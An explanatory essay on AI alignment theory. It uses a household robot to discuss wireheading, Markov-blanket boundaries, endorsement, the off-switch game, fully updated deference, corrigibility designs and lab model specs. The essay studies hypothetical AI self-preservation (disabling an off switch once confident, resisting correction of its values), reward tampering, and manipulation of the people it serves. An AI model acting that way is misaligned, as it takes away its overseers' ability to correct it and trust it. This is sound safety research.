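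For Emmy, even "choose the best action" is hard to define. A maximiser compares what would happen if it took each action, but an agent that knows its own program may work out which action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either five dollars or ten. It looks for a proof that "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", for some values of x and y. If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

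If there were a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", the agent would find it and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and this can be proved in the agent's own logic. By Löb's theorem, the statement must then be provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. A real kitchen robot is unlikely to choose this way, but the example shows how much the usual definition of maximising relies on a clear line between the chooser and the world.

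Without that line, wireheading is also possible. The term comes from running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres, and now covers any case where a system interferes with its measure of success instead of succeeding. Suppose the robot earns one point for each good dinner and keeps the total on a memory chip that can store numbers up to a million. If its goal is a high total, its best plan is to write in a million and stop anyone from touching the chip. People do something similar. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* describes a person who wants to be successful and ends up pursuing the internal evidence of success.

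A robot whose goal is about the dinners themselves has no reason to alter the chip, because it can foresee that doing so won't feed anyone. This doesn't fully solve the problem for value learning, because if the robot's goal is to satisfy whatever Maria values, the standard of success is in her brain, which the robot can also influence. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is much like writing a million on the chip. Fixing the standard to Maria's values on one particular day would put it out of the robot's reach, but would have the same drawback as the initial standard.

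### Drawing the line with a Markov blanket

If designers could define a person's boundary mathematically, they could tell a machine not to cross it. A popular candidate is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

In words, once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. For example, the inside could be Maria's beliefs, the outside the weather, and the blanket everything that reaches her senses. If she hears drumming on the roof, she gives rain a probability of, say, 0.95. She gives it the same probability whether the sound comes from rain or from a recording the robot is playing.

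In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defines the boundary of a living thing as an approximate Markov blanket with a direction. Its passive part, such as eyes and ears, carries influence inwards, and its active part, such as hands and voice, carries influence outwards. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the idea with two chains of events. In one, a person influences her own future, and in the other, the environment influences its future. The two chains affect each other through the boundary between them.

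The separation is only approximate, so Critch's approach measures how much influence bypasses the boundary. Infiltration is the extra information the outside gives about the person's next internal state and actions when we know her present internal state and boundary. If all outside influence passes through the boundary, infiltration is zero. A machine could therefore respect Maria's boundary without first working out her values.

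Abram Demski (2023) objects in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that agents move while a Markov blanket stays where it is, and credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose the variables in our model describe small regions of space and time, and the grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket belongs to the model as a whole, which contains both possible hops, so the same blanket has to fit either one, even after we learn which way the grasshopper went. A blanket that includes both paths also includes some empty air, while one that includes only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be loses it when it hops.

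A commenter replied that the variables needn't describe fixed places. They could include the temperature of Maria's skin, wherever she is. Other replies added that blankets can move and let matter through, as they must if Maria is to eat and breathe. Demski withdrew the strong form of the objection but still saw a problem. Critch wants a boundary with inputs and outputs, which requires knowing what causes what, and that is harder to work out if the blanket's variables are complicated functions of the underlying physics. Designers could instead start with a model in which Maria is already a separate object, but then they wouldn't need a blanket to find her.

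Even a perfect Markov blanket would leave two problems. First, *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has a fairly clear boundary too, so having a boundary isn't enough to identify someone to respect. Second, whether a person's boundary is crossed doesn't settle whether she has been respected. The robot deceives Maria without crossing hers, because the recording of rain reaches her through her ears as real rain would, while a surgeon who removes her appendix with her consent cuts through it.

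### Endorsement and legitimacy

Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, offers concepts that may do better at this. Endorsement concerns whether one person would adopt another's conclusions on learning what they were. For beliefs,

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the fish is fresh. She endorses the fishmonger's belief about this if she would adopt his probability, whatever it was, on learning it. For example, if she learned that he was 90 per cent sure, she would become 90 per cent sure too. She needn't think he is infallible, only that she has nothing to add. To her, his belief is a fact about him that she has to translate into her own terms.

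Demski extends this to choices. Maria endorses the robot's cooking if, given the same goal, she would copy whatever it chose. When the goal is her own, Demski calls the endorsement "absolute" and suggests that a person who absolutely endorsed another agent's actions should be willing to let that agent rewrite her. This bears directly on Bob's case, because manipulation works by changing the person who judges, while endorsement depends on what she would conclude with her present judgement, before anyone has changed her.

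The robot faces a difficulty if it uses the same definition to recognise whom it should respect. A commenter asked whether people could then recognise only agents at least as capable as themselves, since a strong chess player wouldn't copy a weaker one's moves. A very capable robot might likewise find nothing in Maria's choices to copy. Demski's answer is to judge her from the viewpoint of an observer with less knowledge and computing power, to whom her choices would look skilful.

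Present endorsement can also be mistaken. Demski therefore adds legitimacy, which, like goodness, is what people actually care about. Endorsement and utility are more general notions that apply to any agent. A way of reasoning is legitimate if it reliably tends towards the truth, as correct proofs and well-conducted science do. Wireheading isn't legitimate. Demski has no formal definition of legitimacy, so this describes the target but doesn't provide a test for it. He expects that designers may have to align machines to some form of endorsement and hope that it is close enough to legitimacy.

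### Advice, advertising, education and medicine

Advice is the easiest case. If the robot tells Maria that her father's soup contains too much salt for his blood pressure, and she trusts it about salt, she endorses the belief and changes the recipe. But she can endorse the robot's beliefs without endorsing its choice of which ones to tell her. A robot that preferred to make soup could mention every true fact in favour of soup and none in favour of stew. She would accept each fact but object to the selection if she knew about it.

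An honest sign saying "caught this morning" works like advice, but an advertisement that plays a happy family song whenever fish appears makes Maria like fish without telling her anything about it. If she learned why she liked it, she wouldn't treat her liking as evidence that fish was good. Endorsement therefore distinguishes the sign from the song, which a Markov blanket treats alike because both reach her through her eyes and ears. The real-time standard might favour the song, because she would enjoy her fish more.

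Requiring endorsement can be too strict in education. Demski gives the example of a child who feels forced to do maths homework and later comes to love mathematics because of it. The child wouldn't have consented, and under ParetoUD could have vetoed the homework. The child's later gratitude can't show that the homework was justified, since Bob is also grateful after being influenced. Judging by legitimacy gives the answer most people want, that the homework was acceptable, because learning mathematics makes a person better at finding out what is true. But Demski thinks it would be wrong to build a superintelligence that overrode people's endorsement in such cases, since its designer would be imposing their own guess about what is legitimate on everyone else.

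Medical treatment often changes people without giving them reasons. A patient who takes an antidepressant, for example, may want different things a month later. She can still endorse the change beforehand if she trusts her doctor's judgement about what the drug will do. Demski accepts that some drugs affect reasoning legitimately and others don't. The case is harder when a patient's illness makes her refuse treatment, perhaps because she believes that her doctors are poisoning her. She may endorse the treatment only after she has had it. The rules that doctors and courts use for such cases rely on a judgement about which of her states is the healthy one, which is much like choosing a privileged Bob.

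The timing of approval causes trouble even when everyone is well and honest. Suppose the robot suggests one small change to Maria's habits each week for a year, and she endorses each one. By December she may be someone she would have refused to become in January. Requiring her approval for the whole plan in January would prevent the robot from adapting as she learns. But if it needs only her approval each week, it can change her a great deal, and a maximiser that scores higher when she changes in a particular way has a strong incentive to look for a series of steps that she will accept one at a time.

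## Designs that need fewer of the premises

The full proposal fails if any of its five premises is false, so several researchers have looked for designs that need fewer. Some of these designs still aim at human values but let people correct the system while it learns them, and others give the system a more modest aim.

### A robot that is unsure what Maria wants

In Russell's assistance games, the robot's goal is to satisfy Maria's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are. This uncertainty relaxes Premise 3, because the robot can be useful before it has learned her values. It also relaxes Premise 5 while she can stop the robot from acting on a mistake. Premises 2 and 4 remain, since Maria must still have something close to a utility function and the designers must still give the robot the goal of satisfying it.

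*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple game of this kind. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot has a plan for rearranging Maria's kitchen. It thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one:

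Acting at once: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Waiting for Maria: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot gains 5 points by leaving the switch alone, although nobody has given it a rule about switches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who judges correctly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. It gains because Maria's decision depends on the value of the plan. If lightning, rather than Maria, might switch the robot off, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't be higher than the better of the two.

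People also make mistakes. Let p be the probability, at least one half, that the robot gives to the plan's being good, and let e be the chance that Maria judges it wrongly. The gain from waiting, compared with acting at once, is then

10 × (1 − p − e)

So the robot waits only if Maria is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Maria never errs | She errs 5% of the time | She errs 20% of the time |
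|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar version with two probabilities. In the original paper, the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × P(Maria overrules the robot's best guess)

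s measures how much more likely Maria becomes, on average, to allow the plan as its value rises. If the robot expects the plan to be worth 5, with a standard deviation of 10, and Maria never errs, the gain is 3.52 − 1.54, or about 2 points. The first term shrinks when the robot is more certain or when Maria's decisions depend less on the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

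*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But if designers exaggerate that uncertainty, the robot can't tell which plans are worth proposing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from.

### What happens when the robot has learned enough

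The calculation so far assumes that the robot can learn about the plan only by waiting for Maria's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot could find out for certain whether Maria would like the new kitchen by watching her for a week, and that she errs 10 per cent of the time when asked. Asking her is worth 4 points. Watching her and then deciding is worth 5, if the delay loses no points. The robot therefore has a reason to stop her switching it off during the week, and afterwards it has no reason to defer to her about the kitchen.

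Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute raised this objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference, against the assistance games that Russell's centre at Berkeley favours. The problem does no harm if the robot has learned Maria's values correctly, but a robot that learns by a faulty method can become certain of the wrong answer and explain away her protests. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to listen to people about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips.

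Making the robot's uncertainty impossible to reduce doesn't help, because the robot would then learn nothing about Maria's values when she reaches for the switch. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is more to learn, but doesn't find the problem very compelling. One defence is that a robot with a sound learning method would end up with the right values and wouldn't need to defer. That may be true, but it depends fully on Premise 3, and many researchers wanted a correctable machine because they doubted that premise.

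Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, gives a different answer in the discussion under Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He argues that a good reasoner never becomes impossible to correct. If the robot saw a one in a billion chance that Maria would be frightened enough to shut it down, and she then tried to, it should suspect that it had overlooked something and look for new hypotheses. This works only if her fear surprises the robot. If it believes that people often panic about changes they later enjoy, it could have predicted her fear and will learn little from it. Dearnaley also thinks that a very capable and well-aligned AI needn't obey every command to shut down, such as one from a small child. Gillen replies that the point of a correctable machine is that it stays correctable even if its designers made mistakes about its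 goal.

Another option is to separate the shutdown command from everything else the robot learns about Maria. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds such a command to the assistance game and treats it as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The robot should neither block the command nor try to bring it about. Meeting both conditions is hard because a robot that scores too little for stopping will try to prevent shutdown, and one that scores too much may provoke Maria into shutting it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Soares and others could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

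### Values that are nearly right

Dearnaley's own approach weakens Premise 4. The designers needn't give the system the right goal at the first attempt, and the system shouldn't keep the goal it starts with. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, he argues that misalignment is a design flaw which people ought to correct. If a capable AI is close enough to caring about people, he expects it to want its own errors fixed, so that its goals move towards people's goals as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Value learners are designed to do this, and Dearnaley thinks other capable systems could work out for themselves that they should become value learners.

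*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out what "close enough" means:

- The AI is willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and it stays willing after each change.
- The changes aim at what people want, and the AI cares about this as well as knowing it.
- Repeated changes make progress overall and never take the AI so far off course that it stops improving. This requires enough ability to help with a difficult research project on human values and AI engineering.

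The AI must also avoid irreversible harm along the way, above all killing the people whose values it is learning.

The first requirement conflicts with the usual argument that a system will protect its goals. Dearnaley accepts that a replacement ranking will always score worse by the system's present ranking and better by its own. He concludes that neither result is informative, and that a clever enough AI would instead look for evidence about which ranking is closer to what people want. But a robot that cares only about V has no reason to look for that evidence, because it only needs to compare its options by how much V they lead to. Dearnaley's argument therefore depends mostly on the second requirement.

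We can see how much work by returning to the robot whose V scores soup at 8 and stew at 5, although Maria's real values are 4 and 9. Suppose it now knows this and has mixed motives, with a weight w on whatever Maria values and 1 − w on V. If it lets her correct V, it loses 3 points by V and gains 5 by her values. (This assumes that both scales use the same unit.) It lets her do so if

5w > 3 × (1 − w)

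which means that w must be more than 0.375. Below that weight, it will resist. The threshold would be different for another mistake, so a robot could accept correction about dinner and resist it about something V scores more heavily.

Dearnaley worries most about one rival motive, self-interest, which a language model can pick up from human writing. He argues that self-interest makes sense for living things, which evolved, but is a manufacturing fault in an AI. An AI with only a little self-interest would therefore want people to remove it. An AI with as much as a person has might admit the fault and keep it anyway, and would be outside the basin.

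This argument depends on the word "purpose". Dearnaley says that a manufactured object gets its purpose from its makers, so an AI's purpose is to do what they would have wanted. A commenter objected that "purpose" can mean either why someone made a thing or what the thing itself is trying to do. An AI could understand that its goal was not the one its makers intended and still pursue it. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a system to act reliably as though its purpose were to do what people want. Another commenter noticed that his definition traces purposes back to genetic fitness, so it seems to imply that an AI should maximise the number of its makers' descendants, which hardly anybody wants.

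The approach deals better with the possibility that people's values have no single correct version. The two versions of Maria who disagree about the care home both want her father to be free from pain, so a robot that doesn't yet understand this can get closer to both versions' values by learning it. It has to choose between them only when a change would move it closer to one and further from the other.

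Gillen objects that people won't be able to find the errors that matter. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, and must then promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests can reveal leaks but not the effects of salt, rust and large waves, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. He argues that AI developers lack such a theory for what happens when a system has carried out several large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. They can train away bad behaviour they see, but this may only teach the system to pass the test.

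Dearnaley replies that engineers always extend their tests step by step, and that the AI can do more of the work as it becomes more capable. Gillen answers that the AI would also be guessing about most of the important changes, and that once it finds an unintended goal of its own, it may no longer want to report it. Another commenter asks why the AI couldn't notice problems as they arose and warn people in time. Gillen agrees this could happen when the change is gradual, but he thinks many changes would be sudden or hard to catch. The basin therefore gives developers a reason to hope that a nearly right system will help them, but they still need another way to find out whether theirs is nearly right.

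### Making correction the goal

Perhaps designers should aim for corrigibility itself and leave human values to people. A corrigible robot doesn't need a list of Maria's ends or a utility function that combines them, so this approach drops Premises 1 and 2, and the robot doesn't have to learn such a function. It also drops Premise 5, because the robot doesn't have to maximise her values. A version of Premise 4 remains, because the designers still have to make the robot corrigible and keep it that way.

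Christiano gave the best-known argument for this target, which *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes. An AI with a distorted copy of Maria's values would pass the distortion on to any AI it built. A corrigible AI would prefer to build one that shares her real preferences, even if it didn't yet know them exactly, because it knows she would want its understanding of them to improve.

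Researchers mean different things by a corrigible AI. Gillen describes three versions: Yudkowsky's understands that it may have flaws and never loses that understanding, Christiano's seeks its overseer's approval for each action, and Max Harms's has the goal of giving its overseer more power without manipulating them. According to Robert Wiblin, Harms would train a model to have no other goal, not even harmlessness, because he thinks current training also rewards models for persisting and gathering resources. A model with no other goal would have nothing to weigh against correction, but it would also serve a bad overseer as readily as a good one.

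Harms himself raises a further difficulty. His plan relies on a wise overseer noticing the AI's mistakes, but a person might be no better at checking a superintelligence's plans than a preschooler is at checking an adult's. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* replies that a corrigible AI will understand more and more as it develops, and will become approximately aligned with people's values. If so, corrigibility would be a safer route to the original proposal and wouldn't permanently replace it. The designers would still need Premise 3 by the time the machine became too capable for anyone to supervise.

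John Wentworth, who proposed redirecting an AI's search towards a concept inside the AI, has hesitated between human values and corrigibility as the target. He used to prefer human values, because people want their machines to be corrigible, so a machine with human values would be corrigible too. After a conversation with Yudkowsky, he reasoned that if corrigibility is part of what people value, expressing human values mathematically also requires solving the mathematics of corrigibility, which might be a smaller problem.

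Either name could apply to his present target. He wants the person and the AI to act together as a single optimiser of the person's values, and he suspects that this requires an AI that doesn't maximise expected utility over its own dealings with the person. He also hopes that corrigibility is mathematically simple. If it is, researchers could more easily check that they had found the right concept inside a network than if they were looking for the whole of human values.

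One simple formula for corrigibility, as a commenter described it to Wentworth, rewards an AI when the user's commands strongly affect its actions and its actions strongly affect the world. Wentworth objected that the effect needn't have anything to do with the command. A robot could earn the reward by placing a coin heads up when Maria asks for the light to be on and tails up when she asks for it to be off. The formula's author answered that the commenter had left out a term linking the user's commands to the state of the world. Another critic doubted that corrigibility is simpler than human values, arguing that a robot that carries out orders as people mean them must already understand a great deal about what people want, and so could equally well carry out an order to build a utopia.

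### Limited tasks and ordinary norms

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that a useful AI doesn't need the ambitious form of alignment. He compares two instructions that Alice might give a personal assistant. She could ask it to help her as much as possible without doing anything she would find catastrophic, and add that doing nothing is always fine. The assistant could manage this by watching her, asking questions and acting only when several independent signs suggest she would approve. Or she could ask it to turn her preferences into a utility function and bring about the state of the world that maximises that function. Byrnes thinks the second instruction is far harder to carry out and far more likely to end in disaster, since a single misunderstanding could ruin the result.

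His design drops Premises 2 and 5 and relies much less on Premise 3. The AI has a task, such as making tea, and a set of tests that every plan must pass. For example, one test may require a plan to match the idea of "causing destruction" by less than 1 per cent, and another may set the same limit for "my supervisor wouldn't like this". If no plan passes, the AI does nothing, so it isn't yet safe to put it in charge of a car or a power grid, where doing nothing is dangerous.

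Such an AI might be too cautious to act at all, so Byrnes wants it to seek permission. It might then phrase its questions to steer the answers. To prevent this, he suggests that the AI send its supervisor a record of its internal state, with no control over what the record includes, and let the supervisor decide whether to change its motives.

A critic answered that an AI has to know most of what humans value to make tea safely, because it has to know which side effects people would accept. Byrnes thinks this confuses what the AI has to learn with what its designers have to do. An AI that watched enough videos could form a good concept of uncontroversial behaviour. The designers would then have one job, attaching the AI's motives to that concept, however complicated the concept was. A person's exact preferences, with all their oddities, would take the designers much more work.

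That seems right for tea, but another objection applies to any such filter. A powerful search for plans that pass the tests will also find plans that pass them and break an unwritten rule, just as a maximiser finds the rare state that its proxy overrates. The tests are much safer if the AI draws its plans from what people ordinarily do, as a quantiliser does. Such a robot would make Maria's tea well, but would seldom come up with an idea that surprised her.

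### Roles instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the target of the original proposal more completely. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they attribute four assumptions to most work in the field:

- People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
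- An AI serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences.
- An AI serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

They dispute the first assumption, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or courage, and may have no settled way to trade one value against another. They dispute the second, arguing that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a perfectly consistent sadist would satisfy it. The third assumption doesn't make clear what to do when a person's preferences change or differ between situations, as Bob's did. The fourth doesn't account for disagreement about values, and combining everyone's preferences is also too hard to compute and gives people a reason to misreport them.

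"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, while a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. This design doesn't need Premises 2 and 5, because the AI has no single function to maximise. It needs only a weaker form of Premise 3, because the AI has to learn a role rather than all of a person's values.

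In Maria's house, the robot's role could include cooking what she asks for, telling her the truth about her father's salt and staying out of her decision about the care home. A good cook who preferred making soup wouldn't spend a year training Maria to love it. Defining the role this way also avoids the problem of what "I" means, since the standards are about the robot's conduct from the start.

Roles leave many cases open, and people disagree about what they require. Maria may think a good assistant should remind her to exercise, while her neighbour may not want that from his. Roles can also be unjust, as many rules for servants once were. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect disagreement, so they want different systems to follow different agreed standards instead of one powerful system that serves humanity as a whole. But they offer their paper as a research agenda and don't claim to have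 a decisive argument. Negotiation also takes time, and a machine may face a situation that nobody has discussed. This design, too, needs a new version of premise 4, because the designers must get the machine to follow the agreed standards even when breaking them would help it finish a task.

### What AI laboratories ask of their models

Laboratories combine several of these ideas in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers and users. The model may pursue only goals that follow from those instructions and from the document itself. It may not treat its own survival, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves. This is close to corrigibility within a role, and it leaves the model no terminal goal for the world as a whole.

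Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on Claude's judgement. Claude is meant to have good values and apply them sensibly, with only a few absolute limits. But during the present stage of AI development, not undermining legitimate human oversight takes priority over Claude's other values, because flawed training could give a model bad values without it noticing. Claude may disagree openly or refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

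Under the constitution, this priority also should not depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. This directly addresses the problem of fully updated deference, since a model that became certain of its values would still have to accept correction. In an assistance game, by contrast, the robot defers because it is uncertain, and it stops deferring once it is no longer uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that safety researchers will worry whatever Claude does. If it resists attempts to change its values, they worry about that, and if it doesn't, they worry that anyone can easily turn it evil. The post points out that researchers had already argued for about a decade that AIs shouldn't fight such changes. The complaint is still right that a model that doesn't resist can be misused, so it matters who has the authority to correct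 it. A model that accepts changes only through its developer's official process is harder for a thief to misuse, but this doesn't protect against a developer who wants to misuse it.

Both documents differ from what Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, because each company has the final say over its own text. They also describe the model the company wants, and training may produce a different one, such as a model that can explain every line of its constitution but acts on some other goal.
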